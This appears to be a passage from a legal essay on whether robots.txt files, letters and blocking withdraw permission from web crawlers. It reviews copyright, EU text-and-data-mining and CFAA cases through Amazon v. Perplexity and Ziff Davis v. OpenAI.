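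Jones also held that Field was estopped from suing, meaning he could not complain of conduct he had led Google to think he accepted. That holding depended partly on Google not knowing that he objected. Google promptly removed the links when it learned of the lawsuit.

Google would have won even without the licence, because Jones also held that the user who clicked the link, not Google, made the copy, and that the links were in any case fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's consent.

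The facts were also unusually favourable to Google. Field's licence came from his informed choice not to use the tag, whereas a visitor's permission to walk up a path comes from custom. The ruling therefore doesn't settle what happens when a site owner has never heard of the tag. Jones did describe the tag as a widely recognised industry standard, which might lead a later court to assume that owners know about it.

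### Parker v. Yahoo: a question left open

In *Parker v. Yahoo!, Inc.* (2008), Gordon Roy Parker, representing himself, sued Yahoo and Microsoft over their cached copies of his website. His complaint conceded that both companies offered ways to opt out that he had not used. Judge McLaughlin of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania held that this concession was enough to establish an implied licence.

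McLaughlin made clear that Field's scheme to create a lawsuit had no bearing on whether he had granted a licence. That depended on how his conduct objectively appeared to Google, as in the English cases on telling police officers to leave.

Parker argued that he had made his refusal known by registering his works and putting a copyright notice on his site, but his claim still failed. A copyright notice shows only that someone owns the work. Most pages in search results are owned by someone, and their owners usually want them there.

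His better argument was about the period after he sued, when, he said, both companies were still displaying his pages. A lawsuit is about as clear an objection as an owner can make, and it names the people it is aimed at. McLaughlin noted that several courts allow an owner to revoke an implied licence if nobody has given anything in return for it, which is also the rule for a bare licence to enter land. A federal appeals court had gone further and held that filing a lawsuit may itself revoke the licence.

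McLaughlin did not decide whether Parker's lawsuit had ended the licence, because the companies had not addressed the point in their briefs. The judge said only that continued use over Parker's objection "might constitute direct infringement" and let that part of the claim survive. The law firm Proskauer accurately summarised the ruling as saying that Parker "may have" ended the licence by suing. In a later brief, Microsoft also described the issue as undecided, and argued that Parker should have used the takedown procedure in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act instead of suing. On that view, an owner would have to refuse through a particular procedure, whereas land law generally accepts any words that are clear enough.

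The judge dismissed Parker's claims for breach of contract and negligence because federal copyright law preempted them, meaning state law could not give him rights equivalent to copyright. This is a problem for Chang and He, who rely on contract and negligence to make robots.txt enforceable. In the United States, either claim may fail if the owner's complaint is in substance about copying.

### Why Meltwater had no licence

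Meltwater crawled news sites and sold its subscribers a service that included excerpts from the articles. The Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose stories appear on many other companies' websites, sued for copyright infringement. Meltwater argued that AP had impliedly licensed the copying by not requiring those companies to exclude crawlers with robots.txt.

In *AP v. Meltwater* (2013), Judge Denise Cote of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected this defence. She objected that it would make copyright owners responsible for preventing unauthorised use, when the company doing the copying should have to show that it had permission. She also saw no basis for inferring an agreement about how much Meltwater could copy. A missing robots.txt file does not distinguish between a crawler for a public search engine and one for a closed subscription service that sells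 excerpts. Meltwater had no evidence that a robots.txt file could specify which uses an owner allowed.

Cote then considered what AP would have to do if Meltwater were right. AP sold licences to some companies that crawled its stories. If its partner sites admitted only those companies, every site would have to update its robots.txt file whenever AP gained or lost a customer. If they admitted everyone except named crawlers, they would need an accurate list of all the crawlers on the web, which she found difficult to imagine. She added that most people want search engines to visit as many sites as possible, and that a rule that treated silence as permission would push owners to turn crawlers away.

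Meltwater relied on *Field* and *Parker*, but Cote thought those cases mainly concerned the no-archive tag, which serves a different purpose from robots.txt. That describes *Field* well but *Parker* less well, since Yahoo and Microsoft had expressly argued that Parker failed to use robots.txt. Her other distinction is stronger. The search engines in those cases obeyed the owner's signals and removed pages on request, and the owners knew it. Meltwater reserved the right to ignore some robots.txt instructions, which weakened its argument that the absence of such instructions was consent.

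Many of the websites, perhaps all, had terms of use that prohibited commercial use of their content, so they had not really been silent either. In at least one case, Meltwater knew of such terms and copied an AP article from the site a month later.

Both sides dropped their remaining claims in July 2013, according to Justia's *The Associated Press v. Meltwater U.S. Holdings, Inc. et al*, so the case ended without an appeal court choosing between Cote's approach and the one in *Field*.

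### The Belgian newspapers that wanted to be asked

Google had already lost a similar argument in Belgium. Copiepresse, which manages rights for newspaper publishers, sued over Google News and Google's cached copies of articles. Sookman (2012) explains in *Is Google News legal* that the cache let readers see articles that publishers had taken down or now charged for.

Google replied that the publishers could have kept its crawler out. Out-Law, a legal news service, asked Copiepresse's representative, Boribon, why they hadn't. She answered that using the opt-out would mean admitting Google's reasoning was correct. The newspapers also valued the traffic, and she said "we don't want to be out of Google", but they wanted Google to ask first and to pay.

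The Brussels Court of Appeal largely agreed with the publishers on 5 May 2011. Laurent (2011), in *Copiepresse SCRL & alii v. Google Inc*, reports that Google argued that a missing no-archive tag amounted to consent, and Simpsons' *Google loses Copiepresse appeal* adds that Google made the same argument about robots.txt. The court answered that copying requires the owner's prior consent because copyright is an exclusive right. It ordered Google to remove the articles from Google News and from the visible cached links on google.be and google.com, or pay €25,000 for each day of delay.

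Boribon's position is awkward under the land rule. A shopkeeper who leaves the door open because she wants customers can't easily say that each of them should have written to her first. But Google also displayed excerpts, and the court found that these usually gave readers the essential news, so they had no need to open the article. The newspapers could consistently object to the excerpts while welcoming a crawler that sent them readers.

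Chang and He present *Copiepresse* as the EU position, in contrast to the American one, but it was a Belgian ruling. A year earlier, Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, had leaned towards the opposite view. In *Vorschaubilder* (2010), a case about Google's image search, it held that an artist had consented to thumbnails of her pictures by putting them online without using the available means to exclude search engines.

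### From "silence permits" to "Disallow forbids"

If an owner's silence gives permission, a Disallow line may seem to refuse it. Sableman (2013), in *'Keep Out' signs can override open Internet culture*, read *Field* in roughly this way. He described robots.txt as an effective "keep out" sign and suggested that owners who want to exclude robots may even be obliged to use it.

Even if an owner's silence gives permission to crawl, it doesn't follow that a crawler's operator lacks permission when robots.txt disallows crawling. The operator may have permission from another source, such as the oral approval that eBay once gave Bidder's Edge.

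Chang and He read *Field* differently. They take the case to mean that an owner who has no robots.txt file, or has one without prohibitions, grants an implied licence. They conclude that owners who don't want to license their work have to publish a robots.txt file that contains prohibitions.

This step is valid because it is the contrapositive of the original statement. But it makes the file necessary for a refusal without showing that the file is sufficient. The original statement is also too broad. Field had a robots.txt file that allowed all crawlers, and Jones relied on the fact that Field knowingly left out a different signal. *Meltwater* is a direct counterexample, because Cote found no licence even though AP had not required its partners to use robots.txt.

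The better argument for "Disallow forbids" comes from Jones's reasoning. He could attach meaning to a missing tag only because Field and Google both knew what the tag would have meant. If that shared understanding can turn an omission into permission, an instruction the owner actually wrote should carry at least as much weight. Under Jones's test, the operator of a crawler that has read "Disallow: /" can't properly infer from the file that the owner consents. Estoppel would fail too, because the operator would know about the objection.

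A Disallow line therefore defeats a licence implied from the site owner's silence, but the owner may still lose the case. Cote pointed out that a crawler making fair use of a site doesn't need a licence, just as a police officer making a lawful arrest doesn't need one.

### The European opt-out

EU legislators have given posted refusals a legal effect that American judges have only inferred. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive (Directive 2019/790) requires member states to let people copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. Under Article 4(3), this exception does not apply if the rightsholder has "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for online content.

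For mining, this reverses the default in *Copiepresse*. A company doesn't have to show that a silent owner consented, because the exception permits the copying. The owner can end that permission with a posted notice, much as a landowner in Texas can with purple paint. Article 4(3) covers how the owner makes the reservation, and its wording doesn't require proof that the company read it.

Owners cannot opt out of the directive's separate exception for scientific research by research organisations (Article 3).

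The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a duty to look for reservations. Article 53(1)(c), which Chang and He quote, requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must include ways to "identify and comply with" reservations under Article 4(3), using state-of-the-art technologies where appropriate. So an AI company, unlike a visitor to land, may be in breach just because it never looked for a refusal.

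The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific about robots.txt. Companies that sign its copyright chapter commit to using crawlers that read and follow the file as RFC 9309 specifies, and to respecting other suitable machine-readable signals. Signing therefore turns the standard's request into a commitment. But companies use the code to show regulators that they comply with the AI Act, and a website owner can't necessarily sue if they breach it.

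It is less clear that an ordinary Disallow line "expressly" reserves mining. The line is an instruction to crawlers not to fetch a page and does not cover what anyone may do with the text, which was one of Cote's objections in *Meltwater*. Chang and He consider the New York Times's file sufficient because it explicitly prohibits text and data mining and cites Article 4. By their own account, however, the newspaper lists the prohibited uses in comments, which crawlers skip, so the part of its refusal that machines can read is less express.

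### What a machine can read

In the leading European case on this problem, the stock photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit association, for copying one of his pictures. LAION had built a free dataset of 5.85 billion pairs of images and descriptions, which developers can use to train AI models. The picture agency that displayed Kneschke's work had reserved its rights on its website in ordinary language.

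The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim on 27 September 2024. It held that LAION was pursuing non-commercial purposes because it offered the dataset free of charge, even if companies later used it commercially (judgment reproduced in Pesch 2025, *The case of LAION*). LAION could therefore rely on the research exception regardless of the agency's reservation.

The court discussed the reservation anyway. According to *Landmark Court Decision in the EU*, it thought the agency was entitled to make the reservation and Kneschke to rely on it. This matters to photographers and writers whose work appears on other people's sites, because they usually can't edit those sites' robots.txt files. The court also leaned towards treating ordinary language as machine-readable, because AI systems can now interpret it, but it did not decide the point.

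The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court in Hamburg took the opposite view on 10 December 2025. Technology's Legal Edge's *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (2025) explains that German law requires an online reservation to be machine-readable, whereas the directive mentions machine-readable means only as an example. The court held that the agency's reservation, written in ordinary language without a protocol such as robots.txt, was not enough. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* notes that the court applied the standard of 2021, when LAION used the picture.

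Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) called this the first genuinely substantive ruling on machine-readable reservations in an AI context. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* compares it with two earlier decisions, neither of which concerned AI training. Together with the first Hamburg ruling, they show how far the courts are from agreeing:

| Court | Date | View of machine-readable reservations |
|---|---|---|
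| Hamburg Regional Court | September 2024 | Ordinary language may be enough, because AI can understand it; not decided |
| Amsterdam District Court | Late 2024 | No single standard, but automated systems must be able to detect and process the reservation in practice |
| Danish Maritime and Commercial Court | October 2025 | A ban on scraping or data mining in a public web page's policy can be enough |
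| Hamburg Higher Regional Court | December 2025 | Ordinary language was not enough in 2021 |

The Danish approach treats a refusal most like an ordinary sign, because the owner only has to post the words where the public can read them. The Amsterdam test is more demanding but probably fairer to a company that crawls millions of sites, since a refusal buried in a privacy policy is easy to miss. The form of a Disallow line should satisfy either test.

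The Hamburg appeal ruling is limited to the technology of 2021. Software that could not reliably interpret a website's terms then might do so easily now, so a sentence that failed to reserve rights against LAION could succeed against a company that crawls the site in 2026. A company that sells language models would find it hard to argue that its software can't understand "do not use our pictures to train AI".

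Kneschke would have lost on appeal even with a valid reservation of rights. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* reports that the appeal court also accepted the research exception. The court did not decide whether training generative AI models on the dataset counts as text and data mining, because LAION had only built the dataset.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing in the case for 3 September 2026 (dpa-AFX, *Streit um KI-Datensatz*, 2026) and is due to rule on 17 December (Zeitgeistish, *Fotos für KI-Training*, 2026). The court could settle the German rule on reservations written in ordinary language, or it could uphold the research exception without ruling on the reservation.

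### The EU's top court and chatbots

A related case is before the Court of Justice of the European Union. Like Company, which runs Hungarian web portals, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. In November, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose advice does not bind the Court, recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*).

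He still discussed training provisionally. He thought that it involves copying protected works, but that it doesn't conflict with their normal exploitation or unreasonably prejudice rightsholders in a way that would take it outside the mining exception. If the Court eventually agrees, an AI company will often be free to train on a European website unless the owner has made a valid reservation, so disputes about the form of that reservation will matter much more.

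Szpunar's main advice concerned chatbots that retrieve articles to answer a user's question. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) says that this can infringe press publishers' rights in certain circumstances. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, it does so when the answer lets readers skip the article or when the article is scraped from behind a paywall. The Court may also have to decide whether publishers implicitly consent to such retrieval, as Google and the Belgian newspapers argued earlier.

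### Baidu v. Qihoo 360: a breach of commercial ethics

A Beijing court gave robots.txt legal effect without relying on copyright or trespass. Baidu, China's largest search engine, added rules to its robots.txt file barring its rival Qihoo 360. Qihoo crawled and copied Baidu's content anyway and showed it to its own users.

As Chang and He recount, the Beijing No. 1 Intermediate People's Court held that Baidu's robots.txt file was a unilateral declaration, not a contract, and that Qihoo had never agreed to it. But Qihoo had its own robots.txt file, which showed that it recognised the convention and expected other companies to respect it. The court treated compliance as a standard of commercial ethics in the industry and held that Qihoo had breached that standard.

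Chang and He, who argue that robots.txt can form a contract, compare this reasoning to the English rule that courts may read established customs into an agreement. The comparison is a little strained, because the Beijing court had just found no agreement. The court's description of the file as a unilateral declaration fits the land rule better, because an order to leave takes effect whether or not the visitor agrees.

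The ruling is harder to apply to a company that has no robots.txt file or doesn't compete with the site it crawls. Baidu had also singled out Qihoo in its rules, so Qihoo could hardly claim that the refusal didn't apply to it.

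## Facebook v. Power Ventures and after: permission withdrawn by letter or blocking

The clearest way to keep a crawler out is to write to the company that runs it. eBay wrote to Bidder's Edge and blocked its IP addresses, so the judge had little need to rely on robots.txt. In later American cases, owners who had sent such letters mostly relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal statute against accessing a computer "without authorization". It is a criminal law, but victims can also sue under it. Authorization plays much the same role in the CFAA as permission does in trespass, so judges have had to decide how an owner withdraws it.

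### "Let it say so on the web page"

Two appeals from the early 2000s concerned what the owner of a public website has to tell visitors. In the first, Register.com, which sold domain names, had to let anyone look up a name's owner in a public database called WHOIS. Verio, which sold web services, used a robot to query the database every day and then solicited the new owners. Each answer came with a notice, quoted in Stanford CIS (2004), that anyone who submitted a query agreed not to use the data for mass unsolicited advertising by email.

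In the Second Circuit case *Register.com, Inc. v. Verio, Inc.* (2004), Verio argued that it had not agreed to any terms, because the legend stating them appeared only after its robot had sent a query. Judge Leval compared Verio to someone who takes an apple from a roadside stand, bites into it and only then sees the price. That might excuse taking the first apple, but Verio came back every day knowing the terms. A company whose crawler returns to the same site daily would have similar trouble claiming not to know conditions the company has already read.

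The legend restricted what Verio could do with the data but did not mention robots, so it gave less support to the separate claim of trespass to chattels. In *Register.com, Inc. v. Verio, Inc* (2000), Judge Jones of the Southern District of New York held that Register.com had made its refusal clear at the latest when it sued, whatever its terms said about robots. The lawsuit was itself a notice addressed to Verio, as Parker's may have been to Yahoo. Verio's robot could not have disabled the system alone, but the appeal court upheld the injunction because other companies would probably have done the same as Verio.

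The second appeal involved EF and Explorica, two companies that sold student tours. Former EF employees had founded Explorica, which hired a firm called Zefer to build a program that collected prices from EF's website. Explorica then undercut those prices. The trial judge thought Zefer lacked authorization because the program went beyond what EF and its visitors would reasonably have expected.

Chief Judge Boudin rejected that test in the First Circuit's *EF Cultural Travel BV v. Zefer Corporation* (2003). He thought "reasonable expectations" was too vague a standard and that operators of public websites could easily state what they forbade. If EF wanted to ban scrapers (programs that extract data from web pages), it should "say so on the web page or a link clearly marked as containing restrictions". Zefer still lost because it could not help Explorica do what an earlier injunction prohibited.

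Boudin's rule favours crawlers on sites whose owners have said nothing, but it also suggests that a posted notice can be enough to deny permission. A robots.txt file is at a fixed address where crawlers conventionally look, not on the web page or behind a marked link. That makes it a better place than a link at the foot of a page to tell a program to keep out. A court that followed Boudin's reasoning would probably accept the file as notice, though he was not considering such a file.

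### Facebook's letter to Power Ventures

Power Ventures ran Power.com, a website that let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. In December 2008 it offered $100 to the first 100 people who brought 100 new friends to the site. Users who clicked a button marked "Yes, I do!" allowed Power to create an event, photo or status on their Facebook profiles, which often led Facebook to send invitations to their friends. More than 60,000 promotional emails went out this way.

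Facebook learned of the campaign on 1 December and sent Power a cease-and-desist letter the same day. It also tried to get Power to join its programme for outside developers, which had its own terms, but Power resisted. Facebook then blocked Power's IP address, but Power switched to others. Facebook sued on 20 December, and Power ended the campaign about a month later.

In *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Power acted without authorization only after it received the letter. (Vachani was Power's chief executive.) Before then, Power could reasonably have thought that its users' consent was permission to use Facebook's computers. Judge Graber told the trial court to calculate damages only for the period after Power received the letter.

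Power argued in effect that Facebook's users had given it permission. Graber answered with an analogy. A man wants to borrow jewellery from a friend's safe deposit box, and the friend lends him the key. He brings a shotgun to the bank, and the bank bans him. Having the key does not entitle him to go back in, because he needs permission from the bank as well as from his friend. Power likewise needed permission from both Facebook and its users.

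The bank's decision looks easier than Facebook's because the customer was armed, but the argument doesn't depend on the shotgun. Under the land rule, an owner can withdraw a bare licence for a bad reason or none, so the bank could also have banned someone for wearing a hat.

A more serious difficulty is that the letter could be read as banning only certain activities. Facebook demanded that Power stop soliciting users' information, using Facebook's content, or otherwise interacting with Facebook through automated scripts, which might have left Power free to log in by hand. Graber nevertheless treated the letter as ending permission for any access. Power's own statements supported her conclusion. Vachani had emailed that the company should be ready for Facebook to block it and turn the dispute into "a national battle that gets us huge attention", and Power later admitted in the lawsuit that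 it had taken data without Facebook's permission.

The CFAA also let Facebook rely on the cost of responding to Power, although similar costs had not counted as damage in Intel's failed trespass claim. To sue, an owner must have lost at least $5,000 in a year, and the reasonable cost of responding to an offence counts towards that sum. Facebook's staff had spent more than that investigating Power and dealing with its activities. An owner who would lose a trespass claim over harmless crawling could therefore hope to win under the CFAA, provided the crawling was unauthorized.

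The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 10 October 2017, as Robertson and Romeo report.

### Posted terms and silent blocks

Graber ruled that a person can break the law by accessing a computer after the owner has explicitly revoked permission, but that breaking a website's terms of use, "without more", is not enough.

The second rule comes from *United States v. Nosal* (2012), in which the Ninth Circuit worried about turning ordinary people into criminals, because few users read terms of service, the terms are often vague, and owners can change them without notice. Power had no direct relationship with Facebook and did not appear to be bound by its terms. Facebook's letter mentioned the terms, but it also warned that Power might have broken the law and made clear that Power's access was no longer welcome.

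Evading an IP block would not have been enough by itself either. Websites don't usually notify the users they block, and those who find out may blame a room-mate or colleague who shares their IP address. Facebook blocked Power after sending the letter, so the block confirmed a refusal that Power already knew about.

Robots.txt falls somewhere between a letter and terms of use. Like terms of use, it is a posted notice that an owner can change at any time. But a crawler that follows RFC 9309 normally refreshes its copy within a day, and "Disallow: /" is much less vague than a page of legal prose. A rule can also name the crawler it applies to, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. Still, perhaps no person at OpenAI has read that rule, whereas Power's executives discussed Facebook's refusal in emails. Judge Graber left open whether an owner's terms can automatically revoke permission from anyone who breaks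 them. Her reasoning suggests that the owner would still have to prove that someone at the company using the site knew of the refusal.

### Banning one visitor from a public site

Facebook required people to register and log in, but Craigslist, a classified advertising site, let anyone read its listings without an account. The company 3Taps copied the listings and supplied them to other businesses. Craigslist sent 3Taps a letter forbidding it to visit the site for any reason and blocked its IP addresses. 3Taps kept accessing the site through other addresses and proxy servers.

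In *Craigslist v. 3Taps* (2013), Judge Charles Breyer of the federal district court in San Francisco refused to dismiss the CFAA claim. He accepted that Craigslist had given everyone permission to view its site, but thought it could still withdraw that permission from one company, much as a shop open to the public can ban a particular customer. He did not think this threatened ordinary users, who don't receive personal letters telling them to stay away and then use proxies to get back in. The companies settled in 2015, and 3Taps agreed to pay $1 million.

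The 3Taps ruling is the closest a court has come to applying the land rule directly to an open website. Sableman, writing the same year, thought that public sites could legally enforce selective admissions policies. But Breyer's ruling depended on the letter. 3Taps knew it was banned because the letter named it, just as a man banned from a shop knows because somebody told him.

### A robots.txt file in Texas

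A 2017 Texas case mentions robots.txt alongside blocking, but its significance is easy to overstate. David Kent had sold Rigzone, a website for oil workers, to DHI Group for about $51 million. He then started a rival called Oilpro and downloaded hundreds of thousands of CVs from Rigzone's database, for which he pleaded guilty to a CFAA offence. DHI sued, and Oilpro counterclaimed that DHI had used bots to take more than 500,000 profiles from Oilpro's site.

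Oilpro said it protected its site with a robots.txt file, software that monitored for bots, and a firewall that blocked their IP addresses. The file let search engines see the whole site but, according to Oilpro, prohibited scrapers. In *DHI Group, Inc. et al v. Kent, Jr. et al* (2017), Judge Miller of the Southern District of Texas held that these safeguards made Oilpro's claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act plausible enough to go ahead. The Act forbids people to circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Oilpro had abandoned the claim by the time a magistrate judge reviewed the evidence in *DHI Group, Inc. v. David W. Kent, Jr., et al* (2019), so no court decided whether the file was such a measure.

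The CFAA counterclaim survived for a different reason. Miller considered it sufficient that Oilpro's terms prohibited scraping and that Oilpro alleged DHI had knowingly broken them. DHI cited *Power Ventures*, but a Texas court doesn't have to follow the Ninth Circuit. Miller dismissed the trespass to chattels claim altogether. Citing the case as a ruling that robots.txt withdraws authorization therefore combines two parts of the decision that he kept separate.

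Miller's treatment of knowledge is more useful. On the contract claim, he thought DHI plausibly knew or should have known of Oilpro's terms because its own website had similar ones. The Beijing court had drawn a similar inference from Qihoo's own robots.txt file. Miller limited the point to sophisticated businesses, but most companies with large crawlers fit that description. DHI's chief executive later testified that several employees checked a website's terms before scraping it. This was meant to show care, but it also suggested that they had read Oilpro's terms.

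### A page that needs no permission

The cases discussed so far assume that a visitor to a website needs authorization. A 2021 U.S. Supreme Court decision that did not involve crawlers gave visitors a way to challenge that assumption.

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to search a police database for a licence plate. He was allowed to use the database, but only for police work. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that he had not exceeded his authorized access, despite his improper purpose, because the information was in a part of the system he was entitled to enter. Justice Barrett described the question as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry": a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a particular area within it. She left open whether contracts and policies can count as gates or only technical barriers can.

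The Ninth Circuit applied this idea to a public website in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022). hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. LinkedIn's robots.txt file barred automated programs other than a few it had approved, such as Google's. LinkedIn also sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter and used technical measures to stop scraping. hiQ responded by asking a court to order LinkedIn to give it access.

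Judge Chen granted a preliminary injunction in August 2017. According to Dickinson Wright's *Did Data Scraping Just Get A Tiny Bit Safer?*, he compared LinkedIn to a shopkeeper who hangs a sign in the window and then tries to forbid certain passers-by from looking at it. The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction in 2019. The Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of *Van Buren*, and it upheld the injunction again in April 2022.

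The appeal court reasoned that the phrase "without authorization" makes sense only where people ordinarily need authorization, as they do for a computer that requires a password. A public LinkedIn profile requires no password, so hiQ probably did not need LinkedIn's permission. *Power Ventures* was different because Facebook's pages were behind a login. Orin Kerr, a law professor, had relied on the same intuition when he compared a password screen to a lock on a front door.

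On this view, a letter to hiQ could not revoke its authorization, and neither could a line in robots.txt, just as a householder cannot revoke a stranger's permission to look at the house from the pavement. *3Taps* lets the owner of a public website bar a particular visitor, which is hard to reconcile with *hiQ*'s reading of the CFAA. *hiQ* has more authority because it came from an appeal court, though it concerned only a preliminary injunction.

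Haynes Boone's *Ninth Circuit Rejects LinkedIn Efforts to Block Web Scraping* reports that the trial judge worried LinkedIn's reading would let a website owner revoke anyone's authorization at any time, for any reason. Landowners already have that power over bare licensees, and it is uncontroversial. The worry makes more sense for a federal criminal statute, particularly when LinkedIn's members had chosen to make the pages public.

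The shop-window comparison is imperfect because LinkedIn's servers have to answer every request, whereas looking through a window places no burden on the shopkeeper. The Ninth Circuit allowed for this difference by saying that victims of scraping might still sue for trespass to chattels. In California, an owner who does so avoids the argument about authorization but must prove the harm that *Hamidi* requires.

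hiQ's victory did not last. In late 2022 Judge Chen held that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment for $500,000. A contract could still restrict scraping even if the CFAA did not.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon had a better starting point than LinkedIn because its dispute with Perplexity, an AI company, concerned password-protected customer accounts. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer. Comet includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can log in to a customer's Amazon account, compare products and order one.

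Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the store. It repeated the refusal after the launch, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). Amazon also wanted the Assistant to identify itself in its user-agent string, a line of text a browser sends with each request. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains that Perplexity declined, which left Amazon without a simple way to recognise and block the Assistant.

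Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California statute. On 9 March 2026, Judge Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts until trial. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) says that she relied on *Power Ventures*. In both cases, users had consented, the website's owner had refused, and the company had continued anyway. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect.

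On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction in *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*. Judge Milan Smith held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, and he did not decide whether Amazon had effectively withdrawn its permission. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. Perplexity's Assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the customer using it gains the access. Perplexity received screenshots from the user's browser and sent instructions to the Assistant, but Smith thought this did not amount to entering Amazon's servers.

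On this account, Perplexity was like a friend on the phone telling a shopper what to take from the shelves. Banning the friend changes nothing, because the friend never enters the shop. Amazon's letters were clear and Perplexity received them, but Perplexity was not the visitor for the purposes of the CFAA.

Smith also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in favour of the accused. If Perplexity had broken the law, its customers might have been guilty of helping it do so, and he doubted that Congress meant to make it a crime to use an AI agent to shop.

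Smith's reasoning is less convincing on the California statute, which also covers someone who causes a computer to be accessed. That seems to describe a company whose servers send instructions to an agent, but Smith held that the user was still the person who mattered. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the decision but noted that California's law is broader than the federal one.

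The court said that *Power Ventures* had mostly been about authorization, not access. It may matter more that Power connected to Facebook from its own IP addresses, which Facebook could therefore block, while Comet runs on the customer's machine. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, thought a provider that did more to help its users might cross some undefined line and be treated as the one accessing the site. He also wondered where the decision left the users. Smith wrote in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate users through its terms of service.

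The judges limited their ruling to access under the CFAA on the evidence before them, and expressly did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. A trespass to chattels claim therefore remains possible, though Amazon's evidence of harm was thin. It mainly complained that the Assistant made shopping on its site worse, which is weak evidence of harm to its servers. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the district court.

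The ruling is probably little help to companies that crawl the web to train AI. No customer asks GPTBot to fetch a particular page, so OpenAI can't argue that somebody else was the visitor. ChatGPT-User is a harder case because a user prompts the visit, but the request comes from OpenAI's servers, just as Power's requests to Facebook came from its own servers.

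## Ziff Davis v. OpenAI (2025): robots.txt compared to a "keep off the grass" sign

Ziff Davis owns more than 45 digital publications and brands, including Mashable, CNET and PCMag, and puts most of its articles online without a paywall. It sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, scraped its sites even though their robots.txt files disallowed it. OpenAI disputes this. It argued that Ziff Davis's graphs of "GPTBot Activity" might only show the crawler fetching robots.txt.

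Ziff Davis brought nine claims, none for trespass. Its claim about robots.txt relied on section 1201(a) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Section 1201 doesn't require harm to a server, so this claim might have avoided the problem that defeated Intel's claim against Hamidi. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim based on OpenAI's alleged circumvention* (2025) describes the robots.txt claim as a novel theory that plaintiffs are advancing in several cases. According to Sookman, Judge Stein of the federal district court in Manhattan was the first to rule on it in AI copyright litigation.

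### A text file as a lock

Under the statute, a measure effectively controls access if, in normal operation, it requires people to supply information (such as a password) or go through a process (such as decrypting a DVD), with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. Circumventing the measure means decrypting the work, or avoiding, bypassing, removing or disabling the measure, without the owner's authority. Ziff Davis had to allege both that robots.txt was such a measure and that OpenAI had circumvented it.

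A crawler that never reads robots.txt can still get the page, which is a problem for Ziff Davis's description of the file as a gate that a scraper had to "override". OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) replied that nobody can ignore a gate, and compared GPTBot's alleged conduct to entering a building through a swinging door that has a sign asking people to use the revolving door.

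OpenAI also cited *Agfa Monotype v. Adobe* (2005), in which a font company had put "embedding bits" in its font files to record how it wanted people to use them. The court held that the bits did not control access, because each was "a passive entity that does nothing by itself". OpenAI also quoted Mashable, one of the plaintiffs, which had described robots.txt files as a "suggestion rather than a hard rule".

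Stein (2025) dismissed Ziff Davis's claim in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* on 15 December 2025, for two reasons. The first was that robots.txt no more controls access to a website than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn. By Ziff Davis's own account, the directives were "merely requests", and a crawler could reach the pages just by "impertinently disregarding" them.

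His second reason was that disregarding an instruction is not circumvention. To circumvent a measure, a defendant has to disable or void it, such as by decrypting a file or hacking into a computer. Ziff Davis would therefore have lost even if robots.txt had counted as an access control.

### The amendment Stein refused

Ziff Davis had also asked to amend its complaint to add more facts about how crawlers work. It wanted to allege that reputable companies configure their crawlers to obey robots.txt by default, and that a crawler configured this way cannot scrape a site that disallows it. According to the proposed complaint, OpenAI publicly promoted the file as a way to keep GPTBot out, but its employees then found that obeying it hindered their work, and OpenAI "affirmatively reconfigured" the crawler to bypass it.

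If that is true, OpenAI removed a working restraint from its crawler, which goes further than ignoring a sign. But the restraint was part of OpenAI's own software, and Ziff Davis had no control over it.

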